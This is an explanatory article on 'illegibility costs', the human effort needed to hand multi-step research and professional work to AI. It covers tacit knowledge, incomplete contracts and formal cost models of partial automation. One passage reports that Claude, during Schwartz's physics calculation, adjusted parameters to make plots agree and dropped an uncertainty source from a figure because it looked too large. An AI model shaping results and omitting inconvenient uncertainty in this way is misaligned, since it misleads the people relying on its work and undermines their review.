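# Illegibility costs: why multi-step research and professional work is hard to hand to AI

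## What it takes to hand a multi-step task to an AI

Illegibility costs are the extra human time or money that a piece of work takes when someone gives it to an AI system, either because parts of it are hard to put into instructions or because it has to fit in with what other people are doing. These costs may help explain why universities still admit doctoral students and firms still hire analysts, even though the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can pass more or less any exam a graduate student sits and cost far less than a salary. People who accept that illegibility costs exist disagree about how long they will last. Some think they are inherent in skilled work. Others expect better models to gradually eliminate them, or expect them to disappear once no humans are involved.

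### One project, step by step

Suppose an astronomy student wants to find out whether star clusters near the centre of the Milky Way have lost more of their lightest stars than clusters further out. This is an ordinary project that takes most of a year.

| Step | What the student does | What a supervisor could write down beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a question | Reads for some weeks and settles on clusters, because the measurements are new and nobody has compared them | Very little. A supervisor can supply a ready-made question, but then the supervisor has done this step |
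| Find data | Downloads a public catalogue and matches it to a second one that lists positions | Nearly everything: which catalogues, which columns, how to match the names |
| Notice a bad column | Sees that thirty clusters share exactly the same uncertainty, 0.01, and learns that the compilers typed 0.01 for "unknown" | "Check the data", which tells nobody what to look for |
| Choose a method | Fits a line in which well-measured clusters count for more | Part of it. The standard methods have names, but whether one suits this sample depends on the sample |
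| Drop a failed approach | Gives up on sorting the clusters by age, because the groups come out too small | A time limit, perhaps, but not the moment at which this attempt has become hopeless |
| Decide whether to write it up | Judges that the trend is weak but other astronomers will want to know about it | The journal's formal rules, and nothing about whether anyone will care |

The bad column could have ruined the project without anyone noticing. In a standard weighted fit, each measurement's weight is one over the square of its uncertainty, so a cluster with the false uncertainty of 0.01 counts 400 times as much as one with a correct uncertainty of 0.2. The clusters astronomers knew least about would have determined the result, and the software would have reported no error.

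A step is legible if the person who normally does it can state it in advance as an instruction or a test, and illegible if they cannot easily do so. Legibility is a matter of degree, and it can change over time. Once the student has spotted the placeholder, any program can run the one-line instruction to treat 0.01 as missing, but nobody knew beforehand that such an instruction was needed. Some steps are illegible because they rest on tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Others are illegible only because nobody recorded the reason for a choice.

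A statistician who has led the analysis of more than thirty cardiology studies, writing for Boston University, divides the work in nearly the same way. Assembling datasets, verifying variables and writing data dictionaries took more time than judgement. Once AI takes over those tasks, the remaining work is to decide what question to ask, whether the data can answer it, and what would make the answer wrong. The student's bad column suggests, though, that verifying variables isn't always routine. It's probably routine to check for a fault that has occurred before, since it can go on a checklist, but catching a new one takes someone who is suspicious of the data.

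Supervisors already sort projects by how much of the work they can specify. In *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz writes that second-year students at Harvard start on projects with established methods and a clear endpoint, often follow-ups to earlier studies. Later, they get open-ended problems, in which they choose their own direction and sometimes find out that the original question was wrong. The supervisor has already removed most of the illegible steps from a beginner's project, and students learn to handle those steps through apprenticeship. *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students*, from Data & Society, lists what they are meant to learn that way, including how to recognise a good question and which result needs more work before publication.

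Outside research, the same steps are easy to overlook, at least in other people's jobs. Simon Willison (2025) quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who asked whether readers could break their own job into well-defined tasks such that automating each one would automate the whole job. Narayanan suspected that most would say no, but would find the idea plausible for jobs they understand less well. He gave the example of radiology, where he knew of no single task at which humans still beat AI, yet the workforce was growing.

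Even so, AI agents now do a great deal of research work. An agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. By March 2026, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) reported in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* a growing consensus that models had gone from "sometimes useful" to "often fully autonomous", above all in software engineering. While Raffel wrote the post, a model was running experiments from a basic description. The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia* describes nine research tasks that took agents about 15 minutes each, with output comparable to one or two months of a graduate student's work. The prompts were like those one would give a colleague who knows the area. The agents made many mistakes, some elementary, but caught and fixed them quickly. The models on sale in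 late 2026 are stronger still.

### What the person delegating still pays for

Handing over a task leaves the person who delegates it with five kinds of work.

- Writing the brief, meaning the written instructions and files that go to whoever does the task.
- Supplying context, the background knowledge about a project, organisation or client that the brief leaves out. In the cluster project this might be the fact that a rival group distrusts one of the catalogues.
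- Review, or judging whether the output is acceptable.
- Rework, which is correcting or redoing output that failed review.
- Hand-offs, the points where work passes between people or between a person and an AI. At each one somebody has to wait, pick up the thread and explain again.

Schwartz reports that in December 2025 he set out to guide Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, through a particle theory calculation using only text prompts. He picked a second-year problem that he was confident he could solve himself. A one-paragraph brief asking for the finished paper failed with every leading model he tried. He then had three models draft and merge a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Within three days he had a 20-page draft that looked professional.

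When Schwartz reviewed the work, it turned out that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree and had dropped one source of uncertainty from a figure because it looked too large. The central formula, on which all the later results depended, was wrong because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to find this error and about two sentences to get Claude to fix it. An AI can thus redo work with very little human effort, but an expert still has to spend hours working out what needs to be redone. Claude also kept reverting to textbook conventions where the project used non-standard ones, even after writing the right ones down.

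Even so, the paper took two weeks, whereas Schwartz estimates it would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a student. These are one expert's estimates about a problem chosen because its steps were mostly legible, so they are weak evidence about open-ended work. But they do show that a project can have large illegibility costs and still save a lot of time. Delegation is worthwhile only if the five costs together come to less than the effort of doing the job oneself, even when the model is free.

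### The comparison with a new employee

All five costs also arise when the work goes to a new hire. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests that people who cannot find a use for AI ask whether they could hand the task to a human who worked for free but had amnesia and could be reached only by email. If they could not, the obstacle cannot be that the worker is an AI.

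Gwern gives the example of writing a short essay on why cats bite people who are petting them. The essay took an hour or two to write. Gwern values it at about $100, and feedback from several models added less than 5 percent of that. Yet Gwern thinks models of the time, such as Claude 3.5, could probably have written it if they had been given the clippings and earlier essays it draws on, some training on Gwern's style, and a way to insert the text in the right place on the website. They mostly lacked context and a workflow built around them. Gwern concludes that how much people delegate to AI is a poor measure of what AI can do.

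The test seems right about context but leaves out speed. Schwartz had to walk Claude through the field's standard cross-checks one by one, as he would have with a student. Claude did each in around five minutes, while a student who did not know how to do them might have needed two weeks for each. When answers come back that fast, it can be worth explaining something that nobody would bother to explain to an assistant who replies the following week. So some tasks that fail Gwern's test for a human may still be worth giving to a model.

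With an employee, illegibility costs fall over time. ergosphere's March 2026 essay *The machines are fine* follows two imaginary astrophysics students, Alice and Bob, through a first project. The project takes a student a year, though their supervisor could finish it in a month or two. Giving it to a student makes no sense if the only aim is that one result. But Alice does the work herself, and by the end of the year she can look at a plot and know before checking that the normalisation is wrong, so the supervisor has one less illegible step to do. Bob gives the project to an agent, and at the end of the year he is still a beginner without it.

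The main dispute is whether a model can follow Alice's path. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Patel's editors learned what his audience likes by noticing many small things. A model co-writing an essay with him would make bad suggestions for the first few paragraphs, improve once he had shown it his rewrites, and lose what it had learned when the session ended. 4gravitons' *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t* (2026) makes the same contrast for physics, where a mature scientist draws on a whole career and a model by default loses each solved problem when the session ends.

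Written notes help carry context from one step to the next. Schwartz had Claude keep a summary file for every task and read its earlier summaries before going on. But notes contain only what somebody thought to write down. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement the two of them had worked hard for, because the session summary had left out the reason for it. The context that is hardest to state is also the most likely to be left out of a summary, so notes probably help least with the steps that are hardest to hand over.

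Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath Patel's essay that the gap between people and models is one of degree. People learn on the job largely by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and he argued that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good outcomes, could do the same for a model. He said models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He also doubted that learning on the job was what held models back on most useful tasks at that time, and suspected that confusion and poor skills as agents mattered more. Patel answered part of this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that AI companies would have little reason to train a consultant's slide-making skills into their models beforehand if those models were about to learn like employees. This is fair evidence of what the companies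 expected then, but weaker evidence of what is possible. Patel has since brought his forecasts forward.

### The term and its neighbours

The phrase "illegibility costs" comes from a blog post that the astrophysicist Mario Pasquato wrote in 2025 after trying ChatGPT 4.5. He noted that people had joked for a couple of years about replacing students and postdocs with chatbots, but hardly anyone seemed to take the idea seriously. He took a possible reason from an online discussion: the tasks that a student has to string together to do research are illegible. Pasquato joined the discussion and had an exchange with Gwern, whom he credits with the hunch that once some of the work is worth automating, all of it is. Pasquato's own small cost model bears this out. In an essay on outsourcing, Gwern similarly suggests that models may look useless for replacing a given person until quite suddenly they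 can.

Pasquato defines the costs more narrowly than the student example would suggest. He says they arise from the need to interact with humans and drop to zero when no humans are involved. This is true of some of the five costs, since a process with no people in it needs no briefings and no waiting for a colleague's reply. But the false 0.01 stays in the catalogue even when no human is there to read it. It then takes up no human time, by definition, but it makes the result worse unless the AI notices the column for itself. Much of the disagreement about whether the costs vanish without humans comes down to how many illegible steps would, like the false 0.01, still cause problems with no people involved.

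Hardly anyone besides Pasquato uses the phrase. Most of the evidence on the subject is discussed in terms of context, verification, oversight, or the "messiness" of real tasks compared with test questions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026), for instance, explains why success on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, is a poor guide to when AI will do a whole job. The word "legibility" has a longer history, notably in James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, about how governments simplify societies to administer them. In an essay also titled *Seeing Like a State*, Szczesny applies the word to employment and argues that AI is taking junior jobs first because they are the most legible, whatever their level of expertise.

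Illegibility costs arise when people cannot spell out their own work for an AI. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Matthew Carter considers a different problem, in which AI systems make scientific discoveries that humans cannot understand, much as grandmasters now trust chess engines whose moves they cannot explain. The two problems overlap when someone reviews the AI's work, since a result that nobody can follow is also hard to check.

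## Why some steps of skilled work resist being written down

Experts cannot write down everything they do. The best-known explanation, given by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi in the 1950s and 1960s, is that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand without being able to say how. Cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists have heard of this rule, and learning it would not help anyone ride.

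If Polanyi was right, longer instructions will not convey such a skill to an AI any better than to a person. But people do learn it by practising and by watching others, and his argument leaves open whether a machine could do the same.

### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

Some of the best evidence that written instructions fall short comes from sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. It was easy to tell whether an attempt had succeeded, since the laser either worked or didn't.

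Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser, and one visit was often not enough. Two respondents also failed when they tried to learn from people who knew all the particulars but had never built the laser themselves.

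Scientists left some of the missing details out of their papers on purpose. One member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article contains enough to show you have done it but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In other cases the builders did not know which details mattered. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave the example of a big capacitor. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold it close to the top electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench because it was heavy, and the lead would then be too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work.

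Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

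Collins admits that the case probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and few of its tricks had become part of anyone's training. But *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar case from decades later. A Moscow group had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating. No laboratory elsewhere could reproduce the measurement until June 1999, when a Glasgow team succeeded after the two groups had visited each other, with a Russian colleague working beside them. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

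From cases like these Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass through personal contact:

- tricks that people conceal, or that journals have no room for
- details that never come up, because each side is paying attention to different variables
- things one has to point at or feel
- habits that matter although neither side has noticed them
- abilities such as forming a grammatical sentence, which people may never be able to spell out.

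Much of this becomes routine over time, as scientists come to understand their methods or someone develops a packaged version of the experiment. But as long as science keeps advancing, there will be new experiments that nobody fully understands yet.

So a particular step may well be illegible only temporarily, but research keeps producing new illegible steps. A model trained on published papers starts in roughly the position of the British laboratories, although it has also read a lot of informal writing that never reached a journal. Its progress from there depends on whether it can run its own trials or work alongside people who have already succeeded.

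### Standards and contracts

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott described what happens when an authority standardises work that is hard to write down. He used the Greek word *mētis* for practical knowledge of a particular place, such as a pilot's knowledge of one harbour. Officials tend to overlook this knowledge. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which made the timber easy to count and manage. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil fertile. Scott also pointed to work-to-rule strikes, in which employees do only what the regulations require and the work stops.

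A firm that gives an AI its procedures manual has therefore probably not told it what the staff actually do. If Scott is right, we should also expect companies to rearrange work so that AI can do it, get good results at first, and discover some of the losses later, in things nobody was measuring.

Economists reach a similar conclusion through the theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that no agreement can list every contingency, because it costs too much to foresee them all, describe them, and prove afterwards which one occurred. It then matters who gets to decide in the cases the contract doesn't cover. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends it to language models. A complete contract for a model would fix the right action and the right reward, a number that scores how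 good an output is for a given input, for every possible pair of input and output. Nobody can do this for realistic work, so developers end up with a reward that leaves things out.

Contracts between people mostly work despite their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to law and culture, which supply terms that nobody wrote into the agreement. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that is in the way, although nobody mentioned vases. This is a more hopeful view of AI than Scott's. A brief will always be incomplete, but a model that has absorbed the ordinary norms of a trade could fill many of the gaps. Those norms help less when the gap concerns one client's peculiarities. Researchers have since tested models on deliberately shortened briefs.

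### Four sources of illegibility

These explanations mix up several different reasons why a step might be illegible. Serôdio's *Is AI the new breadwinner?* separates knowledge that nobody has written down because doing so isn't worthwhile from knowledge that by its nature cannot be written down. This distinction is useful, but it seems better to add two more sources of illegibility: knowledge that does not exist until the work is under way, and knowledge that does not belong to any one person.

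**People cannot put some skills into words.** In one of Serôdio's examples, an experienced cardiologist can tell two heart-valve faults apart by ear in seconds, though it may be impossible to write explicit rules for doing so. Examples and practice will help a learner much more than better instructions.

Some facts are missing only because nobody recorded them. Anyone could have written "keep the capacitor close to the electrode", and a footnote could have flagged the false uncertainties in the star-cluster catalogue. Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, complains that papers usually omit failed attempts, intermediate decisions and practical tricks, so each new student has to rebuild an understanding that the community already has. The remedy is to write more down, which is the purpose of memory and recording tools for AI.

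**Some preferences form only when a person sees a draft.** Suppose a shopkeeper asks a consultant whether to open a second branch. The consultant drafts a report recommending it, and on reading the draft the shopkeeper realises that their main worry is how much money a failure would cost. A longer interview might not have brought this out, because the shopkeeper had not thought of it yet. Showing people rough drafts early helps. AI makes drafts much easier to produce, but the shopkeeper still has to read them.

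**Knowledge held between people.** Serôdio reports that when chipmakers such as TSMC or Intel move a process to a new plant with the same equipment and written procedures, the yield can lag at first, sometimes by tens of percentage points. The know-how for diagnosing faults is spread across a team, and no single engineer has all of it. Collins later came to see much tacit knowledge as collective in this way. According to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book, Collins thinks society holds this knowledge and individuals live off it like parasites. A newcomer gets access to it by spending time in the group and earning some trust.

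A company that responds to all four by writing longer briefs will mostly be dealing with the unrecorded facts.

### Polanyi's paradox and the machine-learning reply

In 2014 the labour economist David Autor coined the phrase "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating tasks that rely on tacit knowledge. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer has written, so a programmer can't automate a task this way unless someone can state its rules. Autor used the idea to explain why computers had taken over much bookkeeping and clerical work but had made less progress with high-paid work such as management and low-paid work such as cleaning.

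The usual reply is that machine learning does not need anyone to state the rules. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) wrote that it had enabled AI to get around the paradox. Engineers teach a program to recognise chairs by showing it thousands of labelled photographs and adjusting it until its answers match the labels, rather than by asking an expert what makes something a chair. In 2014, Autor doubted how far this approach would go. He was more optimistic a decade later in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), which credits AI with being able to combine information and rules with acquired experience. Qi goes further and regards copying know-how as the core of the AI revolution. Language models learn from huge records of human writing and from working with users, so they can reproduce some of the judgement that people used to pass on only through apprenticeship.

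The reply is right about a lot of tacit knowledge. Language models write clear paragraphs even though nobody has written down a full set of rules for doing so. But a model can learn from examples only if somebody has recorded them. Otherwise it has to learn by trial and error, which requires a measurable outcome to show whether an attempt succeeded. The four sources differ in how many recorded examples and measurable outcomes they offer.

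| Source of illegibility | Recorded examples | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Skill that people cannot put into words | Often plentiful, such as scans filed with the final diagnosis | Often available, though sometimes late |
| Facts nobody recorded | None about the fact itself | Sometimes: the laser works or it doesn't |
| Preferences formed on seeing a draft | At best, the same person's reactions to earlier drafts | The person's reaction, which costs that person's time |
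| Knowledge held between people | Fragments in emails and minutes | Usually slow, and hard to trace to one decision |

Machine learning works better on the kind of knowledge that Polanyi's examples made famous than on mundane facts that anyone could have put into words but nobody did.

Even when an attempt clearly fails, people may not be able to work out which unrecorded fact they are missing. One British group told Collins that it had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy failed and the group gave up without finding out why. The more complex version of the laser could take several weeks to build, which limited the number of attempts a group could make. An agent debugging a program can make hundreds of attempts in that time, so AI should probably recover missing facts much faster in computational work than in a laboratory or a law firm.

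The process without humans that Pasquato has in mind would eliminate preferences formed on seeing a draft and much of the knowledge held between people, but the laser would still need a short lead.

### Which tasks and jobs are messy enough to be safe

Two recent works use these ideas to predict what people will go on doing. In one, *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026) rates social science research tasks by how far they can be broken down into explicit rules (codifiability) and how much tacit knowledge they take. Zhang would delegate literature synthesis and running analyses to AI, and would delegate the choice of method with oversight. AI may help formulate a research question, but theory and judgement about the state of the field stay with people. Every stage of a project mixes work AI can do with work that needs a person. Downloading star-cluster data,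 for example, was routine except for one bad column.

This is a conceptual framework, and Zhang does not claim to have tested it. Its premise that AI has no access to tacit knowledge is too strong. Zhang's own software, a set of 26 add-on skills for Claude Code, is evidence against it, because the software learns how to write for particular journals from annotated examples in 127 published papers, 32 of them by Zhang. A well-connected colleague could often tell you in a sentence whether leading scholars are tired of a topic, or which kind of argument a particular editor likes. Zhang says an AI cannot know these things, but the reason may be only that nobody has told it. Zhang's stronger argument seems to be that checking a piece of work takes the same expertise as producing it, so researchers who delegate everything may lose the ability to tell whether the AI did it correctly.

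The economist Luis Garicano makes a similar argument about whole jobs. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, he places knowledge work on a spectrum of messiness, from a single defined task, such as filling in clients' tax forms, to a bundle of tasks that affect each other and are hard to specify in advance. His example of a messy job is the head of engineering at a factory, who decides whom to hire and which machines to buy, then has to negotiate the plans with workers and senior management. He argues that AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get, but that much of the value in such a job comes from local knowledge.

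*Messy Jobs* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) develops the argument at book length, centering on an autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which an AI can do the work alone. AI makes the worker more productive until it passes that threshold, then replaces the worker. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of Garicano's July talk, the threshold rises as a job bundles more tasks and depends more on relationships. One reason is that people keep what they know to themselves when they don't trust whoever is asking, a problem that a better model would not obviously fix.

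Bundles of tasks can be split up, though. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports Garicano's warning that AI may take over a job's tasks one at a time. If it takes the tasks that needed expertise, more people can do the rest, and wages fall. The summary of the talk also acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will survive, so the theory is so far better at explaining why radiologists still have jobs than at predicting which workers will lose theirs.

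*The One Thing That Could Decide If AI Takes Your Job*, a Capitalisn't podcast episode with Garicano, sums up the book as saying that the messiest jobs will survive, not the hardest. Coy reports a narrower position from Garicano himself, that mess protects a job only if the job is also cognitively difficult. A store greeter's job is messy because every visitor wants something different, but a kiosk may still replace the greeter because the thinking is easy. The kiosk probably won't do everything the greeter did, but the shop can decide that the illegible part of the job wasn't worth a wage.

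## Formal models of partly automated work

Several researchers have written equations that compare the cost of using a person with the cost of using AI, to work out how much of a job a firm will give to AI when some of the steps are illegible. These equations can't be used to estimate the real size of illegibility costs, and most of the numbers below are invented. But they show which assumptions lead to sudden replacement and which let people and AI share the work for a long time.

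One set of symbols covers all the theories.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Share of a firm's tasks that AI does |
| h | Cost of a task, in money or time, when a human does it |
| c | Cost of a task when AI does it, before any human help |
| a | Illegibility cost per AI task when people still do nearly everything else |
| b | Illegibility cost per AI task that remains when the firm has no employees left |
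| n | Number of steps or decisions in a piece of work |
| q | Chance that AI gets one step right |
| r | Human time, or its cost, to prompt the AI once and check the result |
| k | Total human effort per step in work that AI carries out |

### Pasquato's model

Pasquato imagines a company in which AI does a share p of the tasks. Each AI task costs c plus an illegibility cost, which is proportional to the share of work that people still do and therefore equals a(1 − p). The average cost per task is

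C(p) = (1 − p)h + p[c + a(1 − p)]

which multiplies out to

C(p) = h − (h − c − a)p − ap²

The slope of this curve is −(h − c − a) − 2ap. A firm gains from automating its first few tasks only if the slope is negative at p = 0, which requires the illegibility cost, a, to be smaller than the saving per task, h − c. The term −2ap is never positive, so a slope that starts negative stays negative all the way to p = 1, and a firm that gains from automating its first few tasks gains further from automating the rest.

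This happens because each employee who leaves slightly lowers the illegibility cost of every task the AI does. The illegibility cost averaged over all tasks is ap(1 − p), which is highest when people and AI each do half the work and zero when either does all of it.

Suppose a human task costs 100 and an AI task costs 20, so that the saving is 80.

| Share of tasks given to AI | Average cost if a = 60 | Average cost if a = 120 |
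|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/6 | 95 | 103.3 |
| 1/3 | 86.7 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 75 | 90 |
| 2/3 | 60 | 73.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

With a = 120, a firm that hands over one task at a time stops because its costs rise. Replacing everyone would cut its costs by 80 percent, but it would have to automate more than a third of its work before it saved any money. In general, the firm saves money only if it automates a share of its work greater than 1 − (h − c)/a. With a = 800, that share is 90 percent, and average cost would reach 262 before the firm got there.

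Pasquato concludes that when AI costs nothing, only fields where illegibility adds a cost comparable to a human salary will stay free of AI. This is true only if firms automate in small steps. A new company with no employees starts at p = 1, pays 20 per task, and can undercut a firm that pays 100, however large a is. So on these assumptions, illegibility protects workers from being replaced by their own employer but not from competition by a fully automated firm.

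Pasquato cautions that layoffs would push wages down, which would reduce the saving from each further replacement, and that firms care about more than cutting costs. He also doubts that all tasks are equally illegible.

### Costs that remain when the staff have gone

The illegibility cost in Pasquato's formula falls to zero when the last employee leaves. But a company without staff still has clients and owners, who have to explain what they want and judge whether they got it. We can represent this by adding a constant b to the cost of each AI task:

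C(p) = (1 − p)h + p[c + b + a(1 − p)]

Full replacement now costs c + b, so it pays only if b is less than h − c. Starting in small steps pays only if a + b is less than h − c. With a = 120 and b = 30, average cost rises to about 110 before it falls, and the firm must automate 58 percent of its work to break even. Full automation would still halve its costs. With b = 90, full automation costs 110, so the firm keeps all its people.

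As long as all tasks are alike, b does not split the work between people and AI. The cost curve still bends downwards, so the cost is always lowest when either people or AI do all the work.

The size of b is hard to estimate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. This may take more human effort than the one-sentence request and easily checked revenue suggest, because the owner might turn out to object to an app that is legally dubious or that collapses after six months. The more choices the AI has to make, the more such preferences the owner will probably form on seeing a draft. So b is likely to be small for a simple product and large for an unusual one.

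A lasting mix of people and AI becomes possible when tasks differ. Suppose half of a firm's tasks have a = 40 and half have a = 400. Automating the easy half lowers the firm's average cost from 100 to 70. Automating the harder tasks one at a time would raise it again, so the firm stops there. If b were zero, full replacement would still lower the average cost to 20. But if each harder task also has a permanent cost b, full replacement costs 20 + b/2 on average. When b is above 100, that is more than 70, and the cheapest arrangement is for people to keep the harder half of the work permanently.

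*The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews inside organisations, points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. If 90 percent of cases are routine but the other 10 percent take up half of the staff's hours, automating every routine case saves at most half the labour.

### Paying for review once per chain

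The share p leaves out the order in which people do things. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead treats production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, which takes time h, or prompt an AI and check the result, which takes time r per attempt. If the AI succeeds with probability q, it needs 1/q attempts on average, so the step takes r/q of human time.

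The AI can also pass its output straight to another AI step with nobody looking at it. A run of AI steps with human review only at the end is a chain. The whole chain has to succeed, so its expected human time is

r / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where r is the time to prompt and check the final step. Adding a step doesn't lengthen the check, but it makes failure more likely, and after a failure the person has to prompt and check again.

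Suppose an analyst extracts figures from company accounts and then drafts a summary. Extracting the figures by hand takes 15 minutes. Prompting the AI once and checking its output takes 20 minutes. The AI extracts the figures correctly 70 percent of the time and gets the summary right 90 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Expected human minutes |
|---|---|
| AI does both steps, and the analyst checks each one | 20/0.7 + 20/0.9 = 50.8 |
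| Analyst extracts the figures, AI drafts the summary | 15 + 20/0.9 = 37.2 |
| AI does both steps as one chain | 20/(0.7 × 0.9) = 31.7 |

The analyst is better than the AI at extraction. Even a perfect AI would be slower on that step alone, because prompting it once and checking the output takes longer than doing the work. Yet the chain is the quickest arrangement, and would be at any extraction success rate above about 60 percent. Economists usually expect each task to go to whoever does it more cheaply, but following that rule here would take longer.

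The formula also implies a best length for a chain. Suppose each step of a long job takes a person 15 minutes, and a prompt and check still takes 20 minutes.

| AI success rate per step | Cheapest arrangement | Human minutes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | People do everything | 15 |
| 80% | Chains of 4 or 5 steps | 12.2 |
| 90% | Chains of 9 or 10 steps | 5.7 |
| 99% | Chains of about 100 steps | 0.5 |

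The AI is useless for this job until its success rate reaches about 76 percent, at which point it does every step. Above that threshold, halving the error rate roughly halves the time the human spends.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. If the analyst needed 24 minutes instead of 20 to check the joined-up work, the chain's advantage would disappear. The assumption is a serious problem for illegible steps. Someone looking at the final plot in the star-cluster project would not see the thirty false uncertainties behind it, and Schwartz needed hours to trace one wrong formula back to its source. Demirer and colleagues also assume that the reviewer recognises every failure. On the other hand, an agent that catches some of its own mistakes has a higher q than its first attempts would suggest.

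The position of the hard steps matters too. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs 5 units of time per step and 1 unit to manage an AI attempt. The AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps and succeeds 10 percent of the time at the hard half. If easy and hard steps alternate, a job of 20 steps takes 60 units. If all the easy steps come first, the AI does them in one chain and the job takes 51. An illegible step in the middle of a job therefore adds more time than someone spends doing it, because it also splits a chain of AI steps in two. The paper contrasts lecturing, where the preparation comes in one block, with tutoring, where it is mixed with quick exchanges with the student.

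Demirer and colleagues also work out when a firm would reorganise. They describe a process with a short, highly skilled step that is hard for AI and a long, simple step that is easy for it. If the AI succeeds at the simple step with probability q, it succeeds at the hard one with probability q⁶.

- Below q = 0.25, people do both steps, at a cost of 18.
- Between 0.25 and 0.77, the firm uses AI for the simple step only, and the cost falls slowly to about 12.5.
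- Above 0.77, a single low-skilled worker supervises both steps as one chain. The cost falls to about 4 at q = 0.9 and to 2 when the AI is perfect.

Most of the saving comes from the last quarter of the improvement. A firm that gained little from several generations of AI could therefore gain a lot from the next.

Low-skilled supervision can also make slow AI worth using. In another example from the paper, an expert takes 5 hours at a wage of 5, for a cost of 25. An AI that succeeds one time in eight takes 8 hours of supervision at a wage of 1, for a cost of 8. But the lower-paid supervisor has to know which of the eight attempts is right. The saving disappears if Zhang is correct that checking work takes the same expertise as producing it.

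The theory assumes that AI cannot reduce the cost of hand-offs between workers, because much of that cost depends on tacit and social knowledge. A firm can still avoid a hand-off by merging two jobs. In one example, two specialists and the hand-off between them cost 26, while one generalist using AI for both steps costs 16.

### Three tests of the theory of chains

Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas with O*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks across 872 occupations. They used human ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, and counted a task as done by AI if it appeared in Anthropic's published records of what people use Claude for. No database lists the order people do their tasks in, so they had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, put each occupation's tasks into a plausible sequence.

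The researchers found that AI tasks come in runs, or "chains." The average chain was 1.45 tasks long, and the average occupation had 2.10 of them. When the researchers shuffled the order of tasks within occupations 1,000 times, the chains were almost always shorter and more numerous. Still, an average of 1.45 means many chains were a single task.

The theory also implies that AI does less in jobs where the suitable tasks are scattered. The researchers measured scattering by counting the separate pieces of work that would remain if AI joined up all neighbouring suitable tasks, then dividing by the total number of tasks. In a five-task job with two suitable tasks, this index is 0.8 if the two are neighbours and 1 if they are not. Among jobs with the same share of highly suitable tasks, an index 0.2 higher went with a share of tasks done by AI that was roughly 3 to 5 percentage points lower.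 This held when they counted tasks that need extra software as suitable for joining up. With a stricter definition they found no clear effect, which they attribute to how few tasks met it.

Finally, they compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was also done with AI. The figure fell to 5 or 6 points when they compared tasks within groups of related occupations, and to 4 or 5 when they compared only tasks involving the same kind of activity. With those controls, tasks two places away made no difference.

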